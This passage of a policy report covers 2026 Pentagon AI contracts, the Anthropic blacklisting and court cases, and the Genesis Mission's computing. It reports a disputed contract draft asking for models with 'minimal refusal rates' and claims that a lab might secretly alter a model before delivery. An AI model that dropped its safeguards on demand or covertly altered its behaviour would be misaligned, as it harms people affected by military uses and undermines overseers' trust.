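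Google is a partial exception. According to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*, its offer included Cloud TPUs (AI chips that Google designs and rents out) and "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. However, an offer of access does not by itself reserve a set number of chips.

The department added deliverables to the contracts as the work progressed, and the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The redacted text could include a clause about compute, but a large block of chips would be surprising in a contract backed by $2 million.

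### Who adjusts the models

OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands, which run operations in the field. It also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so the difference may not mean much.

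Another document in the release, a version of the contract labeled P00003, caused a dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that this version requires OpenAI to refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal is a model declining a request, usually for safety reasons. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

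OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, says the department proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the department took it out. A department spokesman, Jacob Bliss, says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI.

Their explanation is plausible, but the government's handling of the dispute has made it harder to accept. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received is labeled a draft. In a separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed paper was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the journalists to disregard that. Days afterwards, the lawyer said the paper was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave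 no date. The correct version would settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the department had produced it when the article appeared. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

The department seems to have bought some influence over how OpenAI adapts its models. The February 27 amendment keeps the heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the text beneath it is blacked out. Anthropic also spoke in 2025 of working with defense teams to fine-tune its models on the department's data, according to TechRepublic. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on specialized material, done after the lab has chosen the model's design and data and used most of the compute. None of the published terms gives the department a say in those earlier choices.

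The companies have also kept different amounts of control over their safety systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, says the company retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitors around its models. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, where it can update those filters, and says it isn't supplying any version with the guardrails off. Google reportedly accepted looser terms in April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, adds that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The contract does state that the system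 is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not included because it had refused to drop its limits on military use. The agreements are meant to put the companies' AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

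Impact levels are the department's security grades for cloud computing. Level 5 covers sensitive information that isn't classified. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains that a cloud service must meet level 6 before it can process classified data, and that level 7 is stricter and covers top secret and other highly sensitive material. DW notes that secret is the middle of the government's three main grades of secrecy. Roughly, then, level 6 is for secret work and level 7 is for work above that.

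According to the announcement, the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at both levels. Those resources could be engineers, software, servers or the cost of security approval, and they probably differ by company. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, sorts most of the companies into suppliers of models (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia) and suppliers of the infrastructure to run them (Amazon and Microsoft). A cloud company's resources may well include chips in a classified data center. But they would be for running the models, and the announcement doesn't state how many chips there are or who pays for them.

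Breaking Defense found no dates or sums in the announcement, and SiliconANGLE (2026) couldn't tell which products the agreements covered. The Pentagon didn't reply when DefenseScoop asked whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on the classified networks.

The only term the department publicized is that the AI is for "lawful operational use". In practice, this lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, unless a particular contract says otherwise. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the department was smart to put the phrase up front because doing so acknowledged public anxiety.

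In a July 6 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) argued that the phrase leaves "the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties. A promise to obey the law rules out less than it seems to, because no law forbids the department to use lethal autonomous weapons, and the department regularly buys commercial datasets that contain Americans' personal information.

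OpenAI tried to deal with this by writing more limits into its own contract. A published clause bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. OpenAI also says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change in the law wouldn't loosen the limits. But it has published only selected passages, so readers can't check how they interact with the rest of the contract.

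Warren's main complaint was that the department had told Congress and the public almost nothing about the agreements beyond the phrase about lawful use. In her letter, she asked for the full text of all eight by July 20, and whether their terms differed and, if so, why. She also asked how the department chooses a model for a task and what tests it runs to compare models. Another question was about Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model. If it still hadn't when it signed, the department was paying for a model it had only been promised, or perhaps not paying at all.

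Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell whether the eight agreements oblige the companies to deliver anything by a certain date. They may be firm orders, or they may be little more than permission to sell on a classified network, which would be valuable to the companies but give the department no guaranteed deliveries to plan around.

### GenAI.mil

Most military users use these models through GenAI.mil, the department's web portal for commercial AI. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which uses xAI's models under the Starshield AI name. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but the dispute with the company ended that plan.

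All three models are cleared for level 5, so the portal handles unclassified work. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil is for planning, policy, logistics and administration. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defense official said that Gemini was good for searching and ChatGPT for text, and that people should be able to choose between them. Lopez's Pentagon news story, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, says users can now get a first, second and third opinion.

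The Department of War says that more than 1.7 million people had used the portal by the end of August, out of over 3 million who could. Many of them may not use it much. In May the department counted 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts over five months. If that means fewer than 100 million, the average user sent fewer than 80 prompts, or about one every two days. The department also counted hundreds of thousands of agents, which can use far more computing than a person typing questions. The number of prompts therefore doesn't show how much machine time the portal takes, but none of the reported use resembles a research program.

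New models can be slow to arrive. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, Nextgov reports, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July. It wasn't ready until August 31, even though it was an adapted version of a familiar commercial product, for use at a level below secret.

### Access without pooling

Of the five things a merger would pool, these contracts clearly provide only access to models. In the prototype contracts, the labs promise their best models, but the published terms don't establish that this includes systems still in development. The briefings and risk forecasts partly make up for this because they can help officials prepare for coming systems, though they don't let officials use them.

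The department does get some machine time, because the service it buys includes inference, and a model needs chips to produce each answer. An office that has bought access to Gemini can ask it more questions, but it can't use the chips behind Gemini to train something else. A merged lab could move those chips to other work.

The contracts also do not create a common program. The department signed four nearly identical deals for prototypes, and each lab works on its own models. The department may at least learn something from comparing the models. Kahn argues that users who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the systems work differently and where each goes wrong.

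The department has more influence over the direction of the labs' work, though only for military work. It can choose which problems the labs' engineers work on, ask for adapted models and, in Google's case, reportedly have the safety settings changed. It has no published power to tell a lab which model to train next or to delay one that looks dangerous. A lab could meet all its known obligations to the Pentagon and still race its competitors as hard as before.

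Each lab exchanges know-how with the department, but the contracts do little to spread it among the labs. All four labs might receive the same military test problems and so share a target, but they would still keep their methods to themselves. The government has also withheld parts of the contracts to protect the companies' confidential information, so it evidently doesn't regard what it learns from one lab as free for the others to use.

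Each known agreement is between one company and the government, and the companies are competing for much of the same work. *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026) quotes a Google spokeswoman describing the company as part of a "broad consortium" of AI labs and cloud companies that provide services and infrastructure for national security. That term suggests a closer arrangement, because members of a consortium normally have obligations to one another.

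The closest thing to a joint body is a working group that the department planned to set up in early 2026, with leaders from the frontier labs, the cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI said it would take part, and expected the group to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The labs could usefully warn each other there about dangerous behavior in their models. They are much less likely to explain a better training method to their rivals in front of a customer they are all competing for.

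## What happens when a supplier refuses the government's terms

The Defense Department can use a lab's models only while the two sides agree on the terms, and by early 2026 the department and Anthropic no longer agreed on them. The lawsuits that followed made much of their correspondence public, so outsiders know more about how this relationship broke down than about what most of the department's other AI agreements contain.

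### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed military uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but its terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), explains that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

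In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough from surveillance, because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was never written to address.

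The department objected to a supplier having any say. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, WFMD reported. The two sides were therefore arguing about who decides, rather than about any operation the department admitted to planning. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, a commander would understandably dislike the arrangement. Michael later cited Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid as further evidence, although Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to its tools being used there.

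### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would name the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as indispensable.

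Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave heavy users such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. He said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

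That evening OpenAI's Sam Altman announced the company's classified-network deal. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), Altman said the deal reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force. These limits sound very close to those the department had just punished Anthropic for requesting. OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they sound. Amodei apparently thought so, since a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff called the arrangement "safety theater". Or the department may have cared less about the limits than about Anthropic's public resistance. The passages OpenAI has published don't show which explanation is right.

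Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

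### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had issued his two designations under different laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one of them, along with the President's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that handles challenges under the other law, refused to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges gave more weight to the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict than to one company's financial losses.

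Lin issued a final ruling for Anthropic on August 27. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. But government lawyers also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other lab's model, so their case rested on distrust of the company.

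Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that they had skipped required steps. For example, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin added that her ruling left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

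The department's best argument is that military planners need to know what their software will do. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, but a weaker reason to order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with the vendor.

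On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. This designation rests on a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this definition doesn't require bad motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. On free speech, the majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

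Every lab shapes its models by training them, so the majority's reasoning could cover any lab that refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. If the majority's view stands, the labs' agreements with the government will be less voluntary than they appear.

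Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The full court may well grant the request. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

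The request was still pending in late November. As of December 2026, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contractors may still use Claude for everything else, because Lin's ruling struck down Hegseth's wider ban.

### How long it took to replace Claude

Michael predicted in March that the department could replace Claude within six months. In early June it was still testing possible replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds that Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing intelligence, had switched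 "months ago".

The BBC learned on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The withdrawal took about seven months and ended roughly five weeks after the original deadline. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, while Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports that nobody had explained it.

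Michael's prediction was therefore nearly right. Seven months seems fast for classified systems, since OpenAI and the department took about as long to get ChatGPT Mil onto an unclassified portal.

Much of the rebuilding was done by contractors, which had built Claude into products they sold to the government. Their trade associations told Lin's court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and products that members would have to re-engineer. Some of the damage was outside defense. One company that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The department hasn't given a figure for the total cost, and companies like Palantir have probably borne a lot of it.

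The military lost less in the meantime than one might expect, because Claude kept running. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and it couldn't have switched off the installed models anyway. The department had feared that a supplier would withdraw its software during an operation. Instead, Anthropic refused a new term and the department chose to leave, which is much easier to manage.

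It is harder to judge whether the replacements are as good. Michael said in September that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. But Michael had led the campaign to remove Claude, and those users may have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official mostly blamed the Pentagon's portal, which doesn't connect to email or other software, and adding Claude to the portal wouldn't change that.

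The clearest loss was Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April for defensive cybersecurity. Officials could replace Claude in routine analysis, but at least some of them didn't want to do without the strongest cyber model available. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos and gave government partners access, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one branch of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest removed the old ones. Noury reported that senior White House officials met Amodei on April 17, after which Trump called a deal with the company "possible". It isn't clear whether the withdrawal in October also ended the NSA's use of Mythos.

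### Replacement and compulsion

The episode supports the case for having many suppliers, although when the dispute began the Pentagon lacked the range of suppliers that officials now recommend. Michael said in September that the department had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". It could recover because rival labs had comparable models to sell, and a merger would have removed those rivals.

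But it replaced a finished product that several companies make. If a lab withdrew halfway through a joint training run, the government would have to find another large block of chips and another team that understood the work. A seven-month gap would also matter much more in a race where the leader is only a few months ahead.

The threat of compulsion is harder to assess because Hegseth never carried it out. No court has ruled on whether the Defense Production Act can force a lab to supply a model on terms it rejects.

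Even a lawful order might have achieved little. It could have lifted the restrictions on the models already installed, since those restrictions existed only in a contract. But the department would soon have needed a newer model, which Anthropic's researchers would have had to train. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery. If officials believed this, they had good reason not to want a model that Anthropic had built under duress.

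This is a problem for anyone who expects the government to create a national project by force. In *AI 2027*, the President closes five companies' AI projects and their leaders go along with it. Amodei refused to give up two contract clauses, although Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The dispute led to two lawsuits, and after nine months the courts had not given a final answer. An order to hand over a whole company would presumably meet more resistance, and the government would need the cooperation of the people it had just overruled. A voluntary merger would avoid most of these problems.

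The threats may have had more effect on the other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, which could make labs quicker to accept the Pentagon's terms. It could also make them less frank. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned in a brief that the penalties would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse of AI. The Pentagon's prototype contracts rely on labs to forecast the dangers of their own future models, and a lab that fears being blacklisted has a reason to leave some of those dangers out.

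The break with Anthropic briefly spread to the Energy Department. In early March its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, paused work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin's March injunction suspended the President's ban, which had prompted those orders, and in August she ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully. Anthropic has kept working with the department's Genesis Mission, though how much it did for the program during the dispute is unclear. The Pentagon's surviving designation of Anthropic as a security risk covers only the Defense Department's supply chain, so it doesn't prevent the Energy Department from working with the company.

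## What the Genesis Mission and the national laboratories bring together

The Genesis Mission comes closer than the Pentagon's contracts to pooling computing power. The Energy Department is trying to connect its supercomputers and scientific data with the AI industry's models in one system, and companies have promised it computing time as well as software. The department has had calmer relations with the AI labs than the Pentagon has, probably because it has asked them for very little that they would want to refuse.

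### The order of November 2025

President Trump signed the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on November 24, 2025. It calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had one product and one general in charge, the Genesis Mission is supposed to speed up nearly every kind of research. Its official goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

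The order mainly requires the Energy Secretary to build and run an American Science and Security Platform. The platform should offer supercomputers and secure cloud computing powerful enough for "large-scale model training, simulation, and inference". It should also offer simulation tools, access to scientific data, and AI agents that explore designs and automate research. It should include foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) for particular fields of science, and equipment for experiments and manufacturing that an AI can direct.

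Trump attached deadlines to most of this. The Secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform, 120 days to pick the first datasets and models, and 240 days to review the country's robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, or by August 21, 2026, the department was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge. A progress report to the President was due after a year.

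The Secretary had 90 days, until late February 2026, to identify the computing available to the mission, including "resources available through industry partners". This is the order's most important deadline for pooling. The provision comes closer than any other in the order to claiming the industry's chips, but it requires only an inventory of what companies are willing to offer and doesn't oblige any company to contribute.

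Trump told the department to write rules on access, security and ownership, but mostly left their content open. The department must vet everyone who uses the platform and hold outside partners to uniform standards on cybersecurity, classified information and export controls. It must also prepare standard agreements for sharing data and models, and decide who owns, licenses and sells the results, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments. A lab considering contributing a valuable model would want to read the ownership rules first.

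The order also came without money. Only Congress can appropriate funds, so the costly steps are all "subject to available appropriations".

### What the platform consists of so far

The supercomputers are the most developed part. In a slide presentation on the program, the Department of Energy puts their combined power at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 billion trillion calculations per second, using about 230 megawatts of electricity. These are low-precision calculations, which are accurate enough for AI and which chips do much faster than the exact arithmetic of a physics simulation. Even so, the total is surprisingly high. Lux, the newest machine, reaches 40 exaFLOPs by the most generous measure, so it would take a hundred of them to reach 4 zettaFLOPs. The figure probably includes machines that companies have not yet delivered.

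Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* describes the American Science Cloud, the software that links these computers, as the cornerstone of the program. A consortium of laboratories led by Argonne, near Chicago, is responsible for the AI models. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Argonne received $30 million for this work in December 2025, out of $320 million that the department awarded that week, largely to national laboratories. A laboratory can use $30 million to train specialist models or adapt existing ones, but that isn't enough to build a rival to ChatGPT.

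The data may be the hardest part for others to copy. Decades of federal research have produced what the order describes as the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, and the laboratories can make more by running simulations. At Oak Ridge, a team with time on Frontier, the laboratory's main supercomputer since 2022, can simulate a physical process and save the results to storage that Frontier shares with Lux. The team can then use Lux to train an AI model on those results. The model may predict in seconds what the simulation takes hours to calculate.

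Some of the science that the program's supporters cite comes from Frontier, a supercomputer that was used for research well before the Genesis Mission existed. AMD, which makes the chips in Frontier and Lux, reports that researchers used Frontier to cut one kind of plant-image analysis from 168 hours to less than a minute.

The integrated platform is newer and less complete. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, who runs the program, told FedScoop that a "minimum viable product" would appear in 2026. In September the program's home page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still described the platform as something the department "is building". In mid-October Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026) advertised a three-day hackathon where teams with federal awards could get "a strong starting point" for moving their work onto the platform and identify technical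 barriers. So researchers could use some version of the platform by the autumn, but most funded projects were only beginning to connect to it.

### Memorandums

The loosest commitments date from December 18, 2025, when 24 organizations signed memorandums of understanding, which state intent but normally oblige neither side to pay or deliver anything. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud providers. Meta was the only leading American lab that did not sign.

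The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes the 24 organizations as "interested in collaborating". To qualify, an organization needed only to have answered a request for information or to already have a relevant project with the department. The announcement doesn't specify any amounts of money or computing power. It states that anything made for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should run on different makers' hardware, which is a sensible precaution because several of the signers make competing chips.

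The memorandums aren't all identical. In FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*, the head of Radical AI, a New York startup with a robotic laboratory, said the company "went back and forth" with officials to fit the document to its specialty. The memorandum introduced Radical AI to the department, but for companies like Amazon it gave a name to existing work. Amazon Web Services was already building AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory.

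### Pledges

The Department of Energy set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to organize contributions from its partners. By July it included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear-weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Some reports give a far larger membership. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) counts more than 340 members, but its breakdown matches the institutions taking part in the department's research awards, most of which are universities and companies that had only joined a project team.

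Members had pledged more than $800 million by July 22. On October 8 the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, account for the remaining $700 million. It isn't clear whether the October total includes the July pledges.

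Very little of this seems to be money. The July pledges included some direct funding, but also computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise and research partnerships. The October pledges are for "AI tools and compute credits". The Energy Department is more cautious in its slides, writing that members "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens (the units companies use to charge for a model), expertise or other in-kind support.

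A credit lets a researcher use a service up to a stated dollar value, at prices the supplier sets. If a company gives away $100 million of machine time at list price, but large customers usually get half off, the gift is worth $50 million on the market. It costs the company less than that if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. Software licenses and model access also cost little to extend to one more user. A $1 billion pledge from Nvidia could mean many chips or a lot of software, and scientists would get very different amounts of computing from each.

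Microsoft has given the most useful breakdown. Its $60 million consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other help. The credits come to about $13 million a year for researchers across the country, which is generous by a university department's standards. Burt calls the whole pledge "a mere drop in the bucket".

OpenAI is pledging $200 million of its own, whereas its Pentagon contract allows the Defense Department to pay it up to $200 million. The companies presumably expect something in return. Scientists who build their methods around one supplier's models may pay for them when the credits run out, and a company that works closely with a national laboratory learns what its scientists need. This is a cheap way to win customers, and it gives the companies an incentive to keep their promises, which a memorandum alone doesn't.

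### Federal awards

Federal awards are firmer because the Energy Department pays in cash. In 2026 it offered $293 million for research teams to apply AI to the national challenges. Gil told Axios that this was about two and a half times the size of the department's next largest call for proposals (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

In July the Department of Energy chose 278 projects. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) shows that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. But more companies take part than universities (157 against 142), partly because large teams had to include an industrial partner. Selection only opened award negotiations, which the department could cancel for any reason.

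The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build and run nuclear power stations more cheaply. If the full $293 million went to the 278 projects, each would get about $1 million on average, enough for a few scientists and some computing.

Twelve bigger awards, worth $159 million together, followed in October. The department also chose six earlier-stage projects that month, and it counts 297 projects in the program's first year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI of every kind, so the projects are more modest than the title suggests. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of its experimental fusion device. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA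 structures fivefold to train models that could help design hardier crops. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on a shared AI system that designs and runs particle accelerators.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, cited a much larger figure of more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the mission. More than a dozen agencies now take part, and it isn't clear how much of the $5 billion is new money and how much is existing research relabeled. It would be a mistake to treat the sum as a budget for chips.

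### The machines

Several new supercomputers add to the program's hardware. The department is buying some in the usual way. For others, it has tried a newer kind of deal in which a company helps pay for the machine and gets something in return.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Who pays | Who gets the time | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 from AMD | AMD and the department | Half for Genesis, half for AMD and paying users | Running |
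| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 from Nvidia | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle; shares unclear | Unclear | Apparently not yet running |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle; shares unclear | Unclear | Planned |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD chips, number unclear | The department, through a competitive purchase | Unclear | Due in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia chips, number unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Planned |

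Lux is the best test of the new approach because it is already running and many of its terms are public. AMD and the department are investing in it jointly, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility operates it for the department. The published terms don't name the owner of the hardware, but they give AMD computing time that it can use or pass on to others.

The operators count time in node-hours, where a node is a group of eight chips. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, half of them for the Genesis Mission. That half is equal to 200 nodes, or 1,600 chips, running continuously all year. Lux has more than 4,000 chips, so the national program gets steady use of well under half of them once downtime is subtracted.

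The other half goes to paying customers, who can keep their results private. AMD will use some of this time to develop and test its products and will offer some to new public or private partners. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 40 nodes continuously or 400 nodes for about 18 days. An AI company could therefore buy time on a government-operated machine, although a national project is supposed to arrange the opposite.

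Lux arrived later than first planned. In October 2025, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* gave early 2026 as its arrival date. It was still under construction in July 2026, when StorageReview reported that funded projects would start using it in October. On November 16 it entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place. Four days later, Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, called it the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live.

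A year from announcement to operation is still fast for a government supercomputer. The department announced Discovery on the same day as Lux, chose it through an ordinary competition, and won't receive it until 2028. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes the two machines as parts of a $1 billion deal with AMD. The officials who prefer quick business deals to long procurements can fairly cite Lux as evidence, although a small machine built from chips already on sale was always going to arrive sooner than a large one that depends on chips still in development.

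Argonne's machines would matter much more than Lux. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* introduced Solstice as the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories, with 25 times as many chips as Lux. Equinox, with a tenth as many chips as Solstice, was to come first, and NVIDIA (2025) expected it in the first half of 2026. If Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live, in November, Equinox must have missed that date.

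The terms for Solstice are the most important unknown in the program. If Nvidia and Oracle took half the computing time, as AMD and its customers do on Lux, researchers would have the equivalent of 50,000 chips. If the companies financed nearly all of Solstice, they might want a larger share, and it could end up as a commercial data center that rents some capacity to the government. Argonne said the partnership would also provide AI computing to the department's researchers immediately, presumably as an ordinary cloud service on machines Oracle already had.

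The Los Alamos machines belong to the nuclear-weapons side of the Department of Energy. The department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) names Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the builder of both machines, which use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

### Frontier models on laboratory machines

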